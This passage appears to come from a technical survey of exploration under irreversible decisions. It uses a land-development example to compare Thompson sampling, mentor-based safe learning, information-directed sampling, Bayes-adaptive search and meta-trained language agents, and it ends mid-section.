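How hard such subsets are to find in general is an open question. Kosoy speculated that the answer may be connected to the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is good enough. If there is such a connection, an agent might be unable to find the most probable subset efficiently but still able to find a reasonably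 good one.

OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to approximate the solution even slightly better than a standard technique does. The proof does not establish the connection Kosoy suggested, which would require a separate argument linking her problem to unique games.

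### Asking a mentor

Sometimes no safe action is informative, as at the fork. In a similar example from Kosoy's 2019 paper, one action keeps the reward at 1 per step and the other leads to a trap, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two possible worlds.

A mentor can provide the missing evidence. If the agent knows that its mentor avoids traps, seeing the mentor choose an action is evidence that the action is safe, so the agent doesn't have to try it first.

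Kosoy's algorithm uses this evidence to make posterior sampling safe. The agent takes the best action for the hypothesis it drew only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it asks the mentor to act. The mentor must never enter a trap and must have at least some small probability of taking the optimal action in each state. The regret bound grows as the 3/4 power of the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the number of requests for help grows roughly as the 1/4 power. A horizon 10,000 times longer raises the regret bound 1,000-fold and the number of requests about tenfold.

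Suppose the valley's owner can ask a mentor who develops at once in the good case and never in the bad one. Whichever hypothesis the owner draws, the mentor would avoid that hypothesis's best action if the other were true. The owner therefore asks immediately and earns 6, as much as someone who knew the truth from the start. But this mentor already knows the truth, and one who had to survey first wouldn't meet Kosoy's conditions, because surveying isn't optimal under either hypothesis.

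Cohen and Hutter give their pessimist a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. The agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor. The more the mentor seems able to improve on the agent's worst-case value, the more likely the agent is to defer. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. With a suitable list of hypotheses and a high enough $\beta$, it is also very unlikely ever to be the first to cause any given kind of event. Such an agent would probably leave developing the valley to the mentor, even after a favourable survey.

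Both methods rely on Bayesian beliefs, which are hard to compute in complicated worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't use them. The agent tries only to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and can ask a mentor for help. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, their algorithm's total added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero as the time horizon grows.

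*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward in a decision process with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. The agent predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. If it has no record of the mentor choosing that action in a similar state, it asks for help and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Wrong predictions are rare, and each does little harm because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar state.

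Over $T$ steps, both regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both bounds are sublinear, but they are close to linear when $n$ is large. Running the agent 100 times longer multiplies them by about 32 if $n$ is 1 and by about 81 if $n$ is 10.

The proof makes several assumptions.

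- What the mentor does in one state is nearly as good in similar states.
- The agent fully observes its state and can measure exactly how far it is from earlier states in which it asked for help.
- The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and that set is simple enough to learn from when mistakes are harmless.

Regret here is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent enters a trap the mentor would have avoided, every later step adds to its regret. But the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor would develop the valley at once, an agent that does the same has no regret and earns 2.

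The bounds also cover the number of questions but not their cost. In a valley with neither news nor a survey, asking a mentor who knows the truth raises expected earnings from 2 to 6, so the answer is worth paying up to 4 for. The algorithm asks because a state is unfamiliar, without comparing the answer's value with the cost of asking.

### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut show that an agent can sometimes learn safely by itself. Their algorithm commits only when an input is close enough to the familiar input that a mistake would be tolerable, and it stops committing where the evidence shows harm. Its regret is sublinear if the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

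This works only if the agent encounters inputs that are safe enough to learn from. Suppose instead that every input is at distance $T$ from the familiar one, and that committing either always earns 1 or causes a loss proportional to $T$. A single attempt risks that loss, while never trying risks missing a reward of 1 in every round, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. The valley's owner has the same difficulty. The owner must develop all of it or none, which rules out learning from a small trial, and without news, a survey or a mentor must either gamble or abstain.

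## Do methods that put a value on information recover the option value?

Thompson sampling, optimism and pessimism choose an action without calculating how much the resulting observation would help with later decisions. Two other methods calculate something like this. The knowledge gradient measures how much one more observation would improve the next decision, and information-directed sampling measures how much an observation would reveal about which action is best. An agent using either method will pay for a reliable survey of the valley. But an agent using the knowledge gradient can ignore useful information, and one using information-directed sampling can develop the valley just to learn whether development was the better choice.

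### One more observation

The knowledge gradient starts with $V_t$, the expected reward of the action that looks best today. For each action $a$, it calculates how much this figure would rise on average after one observation:

$$v_t(a)=\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}\mid a]-V_t.$$

In a bandit with $T$ pulls, the agent multiplies this improvement by the number of pulls left, adds the arm's expected reward on the current pull, and picks the arm with the highest total.

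This works well for the valley's survey. The best choice is worth 2 on today's beliefs and an average of 6 after a fully reliable survey, so the survey improves the decision by 4. Because the improvement comes one period later, it is worth 3.6 today, which equals the quasi-option value. The owner surveys and earns 4.4.

The method fails when one observation isn't enough to change the decision. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) illustrates this with a bandit called "a known standard". The agent knows that the first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The second arm gives a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the agent doesn't know which.

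Suppose the agent gives the better case a probability of 0.2. One success on the second arm would raise this to about 0.43 and the arm's expected reward to about 0.46, still less than 0.5. No single result could make the agent switch, so the knowledge gradient gives the observation a value of zero. The agent therefore pulls the first arm every time and learns nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, its expected regret is 50. Yet two successes in a row would have raised the second arm's expected reward to about 0.60.

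The same thing can happen in the valley if the survey is right only 58% of the time. After an unfavourable report, the chance of +10 is still 0.52, so the owner would develop anyway. One survey therefore scores zero, and the owner develops at once for an expected payoff of 2. But a second unfavourable report would lower the chance to 0.44, and the owner would hold back.

If these weak surveys were free and each took one period, the owner could keep surveying until favourable reports outnumbered unfavourable ones by one, and then develop. That plan is worth 2.22, a small gain because the reports are slow. If the owner could collect 101 reports within one period, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. The plan would then be worth about 4.9 before fees, but an owner who valued the reports one at a time would still never order the first.

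Frazier and Powell proposed a variant that also considers repeating an observation many times. It solves both examples but can still fail when the agent needs to combine several different observations.

### Information per unit of regret

Information-directed sampling values anything that reduces uncertainty about the best action, even if it doesn't yet change the decision. It measures this uncertainty by entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With a 0.6 chance of +10, the valley's owner has 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether to develop.

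At each step, the agent chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over its actions to minimise

$$\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}.$$

Here $\Delta_t(\pi)$ is the expected regret on this step and $g_t(\pi)$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the best action. A low ratio means the agent gives up little reward for what it learns. Russo and Van Roy prove that if the ratio never exceeds $\lambda$, expected regret over $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\lambda H T}$, where $H$ is the initial uncertainty about the best action. In a bandit whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\lambda$ is at most half the number of arms if we measure information with natural logarithms. For ten arms and 10,000 pulls, the bound on expected regret is about 340.

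The agent sometimes has to choose at random, as in the known-standard bandit. If a fixed rule picks the first arm at some set of beliefs, it will pick that arm forever, because pulling it doesn't change the beliefs. A fixed rule that picks the second arm at all beliefs can't stop when that arm turns out to be bad. Information-directed sampling mixes the two arms. When the better case has a probability of 0.2, the expected regret is 0.05 for the first arm and 0.2 for the second, and the agent pulls the second arm a third of the time. In general, the agent never needs to mix more than two actions.

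### Actions that are never best

Thompson sampling and standard optimistic methods skip any action that is never the best one, such as the valley's survey. Russo and Van Roy give a simple example. One of $K$ arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra arm never gives more than 1/2, but the size of its reward identifies the arm that gives 1.

With 100 ordinary arms, Thompson sampling tries them one by one and fails about 50 times on average before finding the winner. Information-directed sampling pulls the extra arm once, which reveals the winner. Its total regret is slightly below 1 and stays below 1 however many arms there are.

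In their sparse-linear example, the agent needs several observations to find the one valuable component among $d$. It can test any set of components, and it earns 1 divided by the size of the set if the valuable one is in it. Thompson sampling tests single components because only a single component can earn the full reward of 1. With 1,024 components, it makes about 512 failed tests on average. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining components each time and finds the valuable one in ten steps. On the first step, the ratio of squared regret to information is about 90 times as high for Thompson sampling as for information-directed sampling.

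The knowledge gradient also fails here if the agent has another option that always pays 1/2. That option has the highest expected reward until the agent has identified the valuable component. Only a test of a single component could immediately reveal something better, so the knowledge gradient assigns no value to testing half of the components at once. Over a long enough horizon, it tests them one at a time.

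Information-directed sampling also avoids learning things that don't affect the choice. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection of products, and the customer picks a favourite from what is on display. Showing everything is always best. An agent that valued information about all the customer's preferences might hide the favourite to find out what comes second, losing half of the possible reward. Information-directed sampling values only information about which selection is best, and that is already known, so it shows everything.

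All these examples are bandits or similar problems without states, so nothing in them is irreversible. The method can distinguish information about the best action from other information, but in this setting it doesn't need to account for whether that action will still be available.

### When consequences come later

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, extend the method to problems with delayed consequences. They replace the regret on the current reward with a shortfall in long-run value,

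$$V_*(h_t)-Q_*(h_t,a),$$

where $V_*$ is the best value achievable from the agent's history $h_t$ if it knew the true environment, and $Q_*$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then acting optimally with that knowledge. The agent averages this shortfall over its beliefs. The calculation uses the same hypothesis-by-hypothesis values as QMDP.

Information may also come several steps after an action. In one of their examples, an agent has to take the same action at every step of a long path to find out whether the reward at the end is 0 or 1. It can leave early for a smaller known reward. It learns nothing until the final step, so a ratio based on immediate information would be infinite at every earlier step. They therefore define a ratio that uses the average information gained per step over several steps.

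That ratio is hard to minimise because it depends on all the actions in between. Lu and colleagues propose a shortcut called value-IDS, which treats the agent as if it were about to observe the long-run value of its chosen action and counts what that observation would reveal. Value-IDS therefore credits the first step along the path with information that is many steps away. For 1,000 episodes of 20 steps each, they prove that expected regret is at most about 224. With simple methods that explore by taking occasional random actions, regret grows exponentially with the length of the path.

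In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, Hao and Lattimore (2022) instead choose a complete policy at the start of each episode. They choose it to minimize a ratio: the policy's squared expected regret over the episode, divided by the information it is expected to reveal about the environment. Regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. They note that the step-by-step method has no such guarantee in this setting.

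The time needed to search over whole policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and the episode length. Hao and Lattimore's faster version maximises expected reward plus a multiple of the expected information, which standard dynamic programming can compute. They prove that this version has the same regret bound if the multiplier is suitable. Another version learns only a simplified environment that is good enough for choosing actions. Doubling the number of states then doubles the regret bound instead of nearly tripling it, again ignoring logarithms. In every version, the environment resets after each episode, so the agent can apply what it learned to later episodes.

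### Work since 2025

Much of the recent work makes the method more widely applicable but still assumes that choices remain available. A Bayesian guarantee holds only on average over the agent's prior, which is little help if the prior is badly wrong. *Optimistic Information-Directed Sampling* (Neu, Papini and Schwartz, 2024) replaces the posterior with one that gives extra weight to hypotheses under which better outcomes are possible, and obtains guarantees that hold whichever hypothesis is true. *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (Schwartz, Flynn and Neu, 2025) extends this to problems in which only a few of many features matter. Under certain conditions, its method has nearly the best possible worst-case regret both when data are scarce and when they are plentiful. Both papers deal with bandits, where choices remain available.

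*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) applies the approach to agents that learn from people's judgements and proves a regret bound that grows with the square root of the amount of interaction. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) adapts the approach to bandits whose circumstances change between rounds. The agent finds the pair of actions with the best ratio in the current circumstances and chooses between them at random. If no action would provide information, it takes the one with the lowest expected regret.

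*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to choose a series of queries and then name the correct hypothesis. When the number of queries is fixed, the reward comes only at the end, so the model can learn to make a query that is useful only in combination with later ones. This solves the knowledge gradient's problem with weak surveys. But the objective is to identify the truth, whatever happens along the way. In the valley, developing and surveying both reveal the truth in one step, so an agent with this objective would have no reason to prefer the survey.

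### The valley with a survey

We can apply information-directed sampling to the valley by combining Lu and colleagues' shortfall with the information each action provides on the next step. Each action's expected regret is the 6 that an owner who knew the truth would earn, minus the action's average value.

| Action, no-news version | Expected regret | Bits about the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Develop | 4 | 0.97 |
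| Wait | 0.6 | 0 |
| Survey | 1.6 | 0.97 |

Developing reveals no more than surveying and has a higher regret, so the owner never develops before surveying. If the owner surveys with probability $q$ and otherwise waits, the ratio is

$$\frac{(0.6+q)^2}{0.97\,q},$$

which is lowest at $q=0.6$. The owner therefore surveys with probability 0.6 in each period. The value of this behaviour satisfies $V=0.6\times4.4+0.4\times0.9\,V$, so $V=4.125$. The exact planner surveys at once and earns 4.4.

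The loss of 0.275 comes from delay, because the shortfall formula overvalues waiting just as QMDP does. The survey still gets chosen because it provides information and waiting doesn't.

The method also responds sensibly to the survey's price. At a fee of 0.6 or less, the owner surveys at once, like the exact planner. Above 3.4, neither surveys. In the news version, waiting reveals the truth and has the lowest regret, so the owner waits and earns the full 5.4. If a bad development would lose 1,000 instead of 10, the owner's earnings in both versions stay the same. But developing at once is no longer a good alternative to an expensive survey, so the exact planner surveys at any fee below 5.4. Information-directed sampling also surveys at fees above 3.4, and sometimes even above 5.4, when the survey isn't worth its fee.

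Value-IDS does much worse in the no-news version. The long-run value of waiting is 9 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, so observing that value would reveal which case holds. Value-IDS credits waiting with this observation, although the owner never makes it. Waiting then appears to provide as much information as the survey, with less regret, so the owner waits forever and earns 0. The assumption that makes the agent persist on the long path leads here to the same mistake as QMDP's.

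Choosing a whole policy, as Hao and Lattimore do, avoids this. Surveying and then acting on the result has the lowest regret of any available plan and also reveals everything, so it has the best ratio, and the owner earns 4.4.

### Information that comes too late

Without the survey, the owner can learn the truth only by developing. If the chance of +10 is also lowered to 0.4, developing loses 2 on average, so the best plan is never to develop, which is worth 0.

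In this case, an owner who knew the truth would earn 4 on average. Developing has an expected regret of 6 and provides 0.97 bits of information. Waiting provides no information and has an expected regret of 0.4, because it would delay a good development by one period. The ratio is lowest when the owner develops with probability 0.4/5.6, or about 0.07, in each period.

The value of this behaviour satisfies

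$$V=0.0714\times(-2)+0.9286\times0.9\,V,$$

which gives about −0.87. The owner waits for 13 periods on average and then develops, although nothing has changed since the start. Thompson sampling does even worse, at −1.74, but posterior-mean planning, QMDP and pessimism all leave the valley alone and earn 0.

The method mistakenly counts information that can't improve any later choice. Developing would reveal whether the valley should have been developed, so the method credits it with the full 0.97 bits, but by then the owner has no decision left to make. The method therefore accepts higher expected regret in exchange for information the owner can't use.

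In the reversible valley, where development yields +1 or −1 per period and the owner can undo it for free, developing to gain information would be worthwhile. One period of development reveals which yield is the true one. In the good case the owner continues and earns 10 in total, and in the bad case the owner stops after losing 1. The trial is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, and information-directed sampling runs it immediately, as the exact planner would. The trial provides 0.97 bits of information, the same amount as the irreversible development.

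A larger possible loss makes the owner less likely to develop in any given period, which limits the expected loss. If the chance of +10 is 0.6 but a bad development would lose 1,000, an owner without a survey develops with a probability of only about 0.0015 per period. The expected loss is about 5.8, compared with 369 for Thompson sampling, although the owner still almost surely develops eventually.

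Planning whole episodes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the chance of +10 is again 0.4, a bad development loses 10, and the owner must develop now or never. Never developing has an expected regret of 4 and reveals nothing, while developing has an expected regret of 6 and reveals whether development is good. The ratio is lowest when the owner develops for certain, for an expected loss of 2. This would make sense if the valley reset after each episode and its true payoff stayed the same, as in Hao and Lattimore's setting. The owner would then lose 2 on average in the first episode and gain 4 on average in every later one, but a valley that never resets has no later episodes.

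A version designed for discounted rewards avoids the bad development, but for a different reason. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* gives every action some credit for the agent's current uncertainty, whether or not the action reduces it. With the valley's discount factor, this credit is a tenth of the remaining uncertainty, so waiting no longer has an information score of zero. With this measure and the shortfalls above, the owner who gives +10 a 0.4 chance correctly waits forever and earns 0.

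This measure still doesn't distinguish usable from useless information, and it introduces other errors. If the chance of +10 is 0.6 and there is no survey, the owner again waits forever and earns 0, although developing at once is worth 2. If a survey is available, the owner commissions it with probability only 0.38 per period and earns 3.78.

| Method | Survey available, 0.6 chance of +10 | No survey, 0.4 chance of +10 |
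|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1.875 | −1.74 |
| Information-directed sampling, actual observations | 4.125 | −0.87 |
| Information-directed sampling, discounted measure | 3.78 | 0 |
| Value-IDS | 0 | 0 |
| Exact planning | 4.4 | 0 |

The knowledge gradient handles the second case correctly if we calculate $V_{t+1}$ using only the choices the owner would still have. After developing the valley, the owner would have no choices left, so the news would have no value and the owner leaves the valley alone. This works because the knowledge gradient measures information by how much it improves a decision, although it accounts for only the next observation.

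Quasi-option value also depends on the decisions that remain. When the chance of +10 is 0.4, learning the truth gives an owner 0.97 bits about the best action. That information is worth 3.6 today if the owner learns it next period with the valley still undeveloped, but nothing if the owner learns it by developing the valley.

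## How much do planners that simulate their own learning recover?

An agent whose plan includes what it will know later doesn't need a separate score for information. The exact Bellman equation is usually too hard to solve, but the agent can search a sample of simulated futures before each choice. A neural network trained on enough problems can also learn to act much like the exact planner. Either method can find the full 5.4 in the valley, but the search may run out of time first, and the network may learn the wrong behavior.

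### Searching through simulated futures

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning. Before each real action, the agent runs many simulations and stores the results in a tree. Each node is a history, meaning a sequence of actions and observations.

1. Draw one hypothesis from the agent's current posterior.
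2. Starting from the present, pick the action with the highest upper-confidence score, based here on its average return and the number of simulations that have tried it.
3. Use the drawn hypothesis to generate an observation, and move to the history that includes it. Repeat from step 2.
4. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it and estimate the remaining return by following a simple default policy, called a rollout.
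5. Add the return to the running average of every action taken along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average, updates its beliefs using the real observation, and searches again. Optimism in step 2 does no lasting harm because the mistakes it causes are only simulated.

Thompson sampling also begins by drawing a hypothesis, but it acts on that one draw, while the agent here averages over many draws before it acts. The agent's choice in step 2 depends only on the history, not on the drawn hypothesis, so all simulations with the same history must share a plan.

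Suppose 1,000 simulations of the no-news valley begin by waiting. About 600 draw the good hypothesis and 400 the bad one, but all reach the same history. Developing then earns 9 in the 600 good cases and loses 9 in the 400 bad ones, for an average of 1.8. QMDP mistakenly calculates the average as if the planner could choose the best action for each simulation's hypothesis, which gives 5.4.

In the news version, the 600 simulations go to the history with good news, where developing is best, and the 400 go to the one with bad news, where it isn't. The average is then 5.4, which is correct. If the news is a report that is right 90% of the time, about 580 simulations lead to a favourable report, and 540 of those, or 93%, drew the good hypothesis. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. Guez and colleagues prove that the mix of hypotheses at every history matches the posterior, so the search never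 has to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree.

The search has to be deep enough to include the decision that the information will improve. The table shows the value of each first action when the search ignores everything beyond a given depth.

| First action | One step deep | Two steps deep, news version | Two steps deep, no-news version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 0 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
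| Survey | −1 | not available | 4.4 |

With a one-step search, the planner therefore develops at once in both versions. With a two-step search, it waits for the news or, in the no-news version, orders the survey. Adding rollouts to the one-step search doesn't help if the default policy doesn't depend on the news, because waiting then looks worth at most 1.8. Guez and colleagues mention that rollouts could depend on the drawn hypothesis. If they followed the best policy for that hypothesis, QMDP's error would return at the edge of the search tree. The planner would then need a three-step search in the no-news version before the survey looked better than waiting.

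Given unlimited simulations, the method converges to the Bayes-optimal value, but it takes longest when two options are nearly tied. In one test, the agent chose between a sure reward of 0.5 per pull and an uncertain arm with an average reward of 0.47. The uncertain arm was better because of what the agent could learn from it, but the search was slow to find this because the two values were so close (10.088 for the uncertain arm and 10.084 for the sure one). A posterior-mean planner would take the sure arm.

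On a nine-state problem, the method earned a reward of 388 over 1,000 steps, compared with 377 for posterior sampling. The gap was larger in a maze with 264 states, where the method earned 965, the next-best method 818, and a posterior-mean planner with an exploration bonus 185. An agent could recover from a mistake in all of these tasks, so the results don't show how much the method gains when a mistake is permanent.

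### Why a short search neglects information

Early in a search, the estimated value of waiting can be too low. If the first simulations to wait in the news version then choose at random between developing and giving up for good, waiting averages 0.9 × (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5) = 0.9, while developing at once averages 2. The search therefore uses most of its simulations on developing, so it is slow to correct its estimate of what waiting is worth when each piece of news is followed by the right response.

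A longer delay between getting information and using it makes this worse. If ten two-way choices in between must all be correct, a simulation that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,000 tries.

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) studied this problem in POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning), a widely used planner from 2010. POMCP searches in much the same way, and Guez and colleagues took from it the idea of drawing the hidden facts only once per simulation.

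In Pokharel's Long Hallway task, the agent is in one of two hallways that look the same. At the far end, one turn gives a reward of 100 and the other gives −100, and the correct turn differs between the hallways. Every other action gives −1. A side passage reveals which hallway the agent is in, but this knowledge becomes useful only many steps later.

The proposed remedy adds a bonus to each action's upper-confidence score. The bonus is based on the largest reduction in uncertainty that the search has found so far below that action, and it fades as simulations accumulate. It changes which branches the search explores, but the agent still chooses its action by average return.

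| Task | POMCP, discounted | With bonus, discounted | POMCP, total | With bonus, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hallway | 2.0 | 28.4 | 4.9 | 82.4 |
| Shorter hallway, starting beside the revealing spot | −26.0 | 55.2 | −36.0 | 89.9 |
| Longer hallway | 5.5 | −0.1 | 12.6 | 52.7 |

In the shorter hallway, the best possible plan earns a total reward of 88, or 44.8 after discounting. Plain POMCP never entered the side passage, so it had to guess at the end. It did badly even when it could have found out where it was by taking a single step backwards.

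The remedy worked less well in the longer hallway. The share of runs that reached the reward rose from 62% to 95%, but the agent wandered so much that its discounted reward fell below POMCP's. The totals imply roughly 40 penalised steps per run, compared with 14 in the best plan. Pokharel suggests that the search may find a roundabout route to the information first and then keep favouring it.

In the valley, the bonus would also make the planner simulate development more often, because development reveals the truth. But with enough simulations, the planner wouldn't make the mistake of developing at an expected loss in order to learn, as information-directed sampling can, because the extra simulations would only confirm the loss.

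Laouar and colleagues argue that reduced uncertainty is a poor measure of the value of information, because an observation can settle a question that has no effect on reward. They compared planners on three tasks with very many possible observations, and a relative of POMCP with its own entropy bonus performed worst. Their planner, which ignores observations that would add little value, had the highest average reward on all three. It gives the search two versions of each action, one that branches on the observation and one that doesn't, and slightly penalizes branching. This leaves more simulations for looking further ahead. However, they warn that the planner may keep ignoring observations if their value is high but hard for the search to detect, and the long hallway has this feature.

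### Training a network to act like the exact planner

A search starts over at every decision, whereas meta-reinforcement learning does most of the computation in advance. Researchers train a network with a memory on many tasks drawn from a distribution, without telling it which task it faces. They adjust its weights so that it earns as much reward as possible over its whole time in a task. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns about each new task only through its memory.

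If we treat the distribution of training tasks as a prior, the average reward in training is the expected return under that prior, so a network that earns the highest possible average reward is Bayes-optimal. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed this theory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, and Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested it on prediction and bandit tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and had a similar computational structure: one could approximately simulate the other. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained network to be Bayes-optimal, that the network is flexible enough and that training finds the best version of it.

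Such a network will give up some early reward to learn. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes a few times on an unfamiliar track to find out how slippery it is, even though this slows the first race.

Suppose we train a network on thousands of valleys, 60% of them good. In the news version, waiting earns more on average than developing at once, so training favours waiting even without a special term for preservation. But this depends on the training tasks.

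- **The tasks must contain irreversible choices.** If the owner could undo development for free in every training valley, the best habit would be to develop at once, which would earn 5.6. In a valley where development is permanent, that habit earns 2 instead of 5.4.
- **Each life must be long enough to include the loss.** Suppose development pays +1 or −1 per period. If a life lasts one period, developing earns 0.2 on average and waiting earns nothing, so the network learns to develop. With news, two periods are enough to make waiting better. Without news, a life has to last five periods before surveying beats developing at once.
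- **Nothing may undo the loss within a life.** If each life gives the owner several turns with the same valley, restored each time, the network can learn to develop as a test. It then makes the same mistake as information-directed sampling that plans whole episodes, and develops at an expected loss in a valley that nobody restores.

### Language models that learn across attempts

Some recent work trains language models this way over repeated attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave a small model up to three attempts at each task. After a failure, the model wrote about what went wrong and started again from the same initial state. Success on a later attempt also counted towards the earlier ones, with a discount factor of 0.6 per attempt. The table compares this model's success rates with those of the best model trained on single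 attempts.

| Task | First attempt, ordinary training | First attempt, meta-training | Within three, ordinary training | Within three, meta-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

Meta-training helped a lot over three attempts but made the first attempt worse on two tasks, probably because the model used it to explore. Exploring this way is worthwhile when a new attempt restores the board, but an agent facing a permanent choice has only the first attempt. *Meta-TTL* (2026) makes an early loss matter even less, because it scores a series of attempts at one task and gives the third three times the weight of the first. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend meta-reinforcement learning to settings with several agents and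 report that their model copes well with unfamiliar opponents.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) applies a Bayes-adaptive objective to a single attempt at a maths problem. The method samples five solutions from the model and treats their answers, along with the correct one, as hypotheses. It scores each reasoning step by its average value across these hypotheses, weighted by how plausible the model finds each answer and how well that answer fits the rewards so far. This trains the model to drop an approach when the evidence counts against it. The smallest model's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose only slightly, from 58.4% with a standard method to 60.3%, but the model needed up to 50% fewer tokens.

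Zhang and colleagues also prove that an adaptive policy can do exponentially better than a fixed one. In their example, the reward is at one of four equally likely endpoints of a branching path. A fixed policy finds it a quarter of the time, while an adaptive one tries the endpoints in turn and always succeeds. The adaptive policy would also succeed only a quarter of the time if it couldn't go back after reaching an endpoint.

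### Teaching a model when to commit

In practice, rewarding only the final outcome is a weak way to teach a model not to commit too early, though in principle it should be enough, because hasty commitments earn less on average. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) proves that an episode's total reward can't identify the value of a single step when good and bad steps can lead to the same total. It instead rewards a model after each question, mainly for the share of remaining possibilities that the answer rules out. In a game about guessing a secret number, this brought a small model up to the success rate of leading ones. In the valley, though, this kind of reward would score developing as highly as surveying.

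*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies reward more directly to the decision to commit. Its models search for something hidden, such as an object under one of several cups. Giving an answer ends the episode, so answering is irreversible and its consequences fall within one life. During training, the simulator computes the exact posterior at every step, and a planner looks ahead from it to score the model's action. If the object could still be under either of two cups, lifting one scores about 0, while guessing scores about −7.4 even if the guess is right.

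Across three models and three sets of tasks, this raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. Two methods that rewarded only the outcome lowered it by 1 and 5 points. On new games of the kinds used in training, the share of answers given too early fell from 81–97%, depending on the model, to 35–43%. On unfamiliar visual puzzles, it stayed above 80%.

The trained models improved because they kept looking for longer. They didn't choose more informative steps, and they were no more accurate than before when they had the same evidence. Before training, when a model had too little evidence and had itself just listed several possible answers, it committed to an answer on 3% to 68% of turns. After training, it did so on at most 2.2%.

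## What would an exact correction to an approximate planner look like?

Search and training both make an agent simulate its own learning. Another approach keeps a tractable planner, such as Thompson sampling, and corrects the scores it gives to actions. One theory penalizes the planner for using knowledge it doesn't have. Another adds rewards to offset the planner's errors in value. In both, the exact correction contains the Bayes-optimal value function, which the tractable planner was meant to avoid computing.

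### Charging for knowledge

Thompson sampling goes wrong in the valley because it plans as if it knew which hypothesis was true. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) proposes a general remedy for bandits. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. Draw a complete imaginary future, including the hypothesis and every reward that would follow from it.
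2. Find the best sequence of actions for that future, subtracting a charge at each step for having seen it.
3. Take the first action in the sequence, update on the real result, and start again.

This method, called information relaxation sampling, builds on a technique that Brown, Smith and Sun set out in 2010 for putting upper bounds on the value of hard planning problems.

The charge $z_t$ at step $t$ can depend on the drawn future and on the actions so far. It has to satisfy a condition called dual feasibility:

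$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_t\mid\text{everything observed before step }t\big]=0\quad\text{for every sequence of actions.}$$

An agent that chooses without seeing the future therefore incurs zero penalty on average, so the Bayes-optimal plan keeps its full value. Because an agent that sees the future can follow that plan or do better, the best sequence's score, averaged over drawn futures, is at least the Bayes-optimal value.

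Different charges give different methods. If the agent pays only for knowing how lucky individual rewards will be, and not for knowing the hypothesis, the method is Thompson sampling. In the valley, the hypothesis fixes the payoff, so this charge is always zero. At the other extreme is the ideal charge. With the valley's discounting added, it is

$$z^{\text{ideal}}=r-\mathbb{E}[r]+\gamma\big(V^*(b')-\mathbb{E}[V^*(b')]\big),$$

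where $r$ is the reward in the drawn future, $b'$ is the agent's next belief in that future, and $V^*$ is the Bayes-optimal value. The averages use the agent's actual beliefs before it acts. The agent pays for knowing its next reward and for knowing what it is about to learn.

### The ideal charge in the valley

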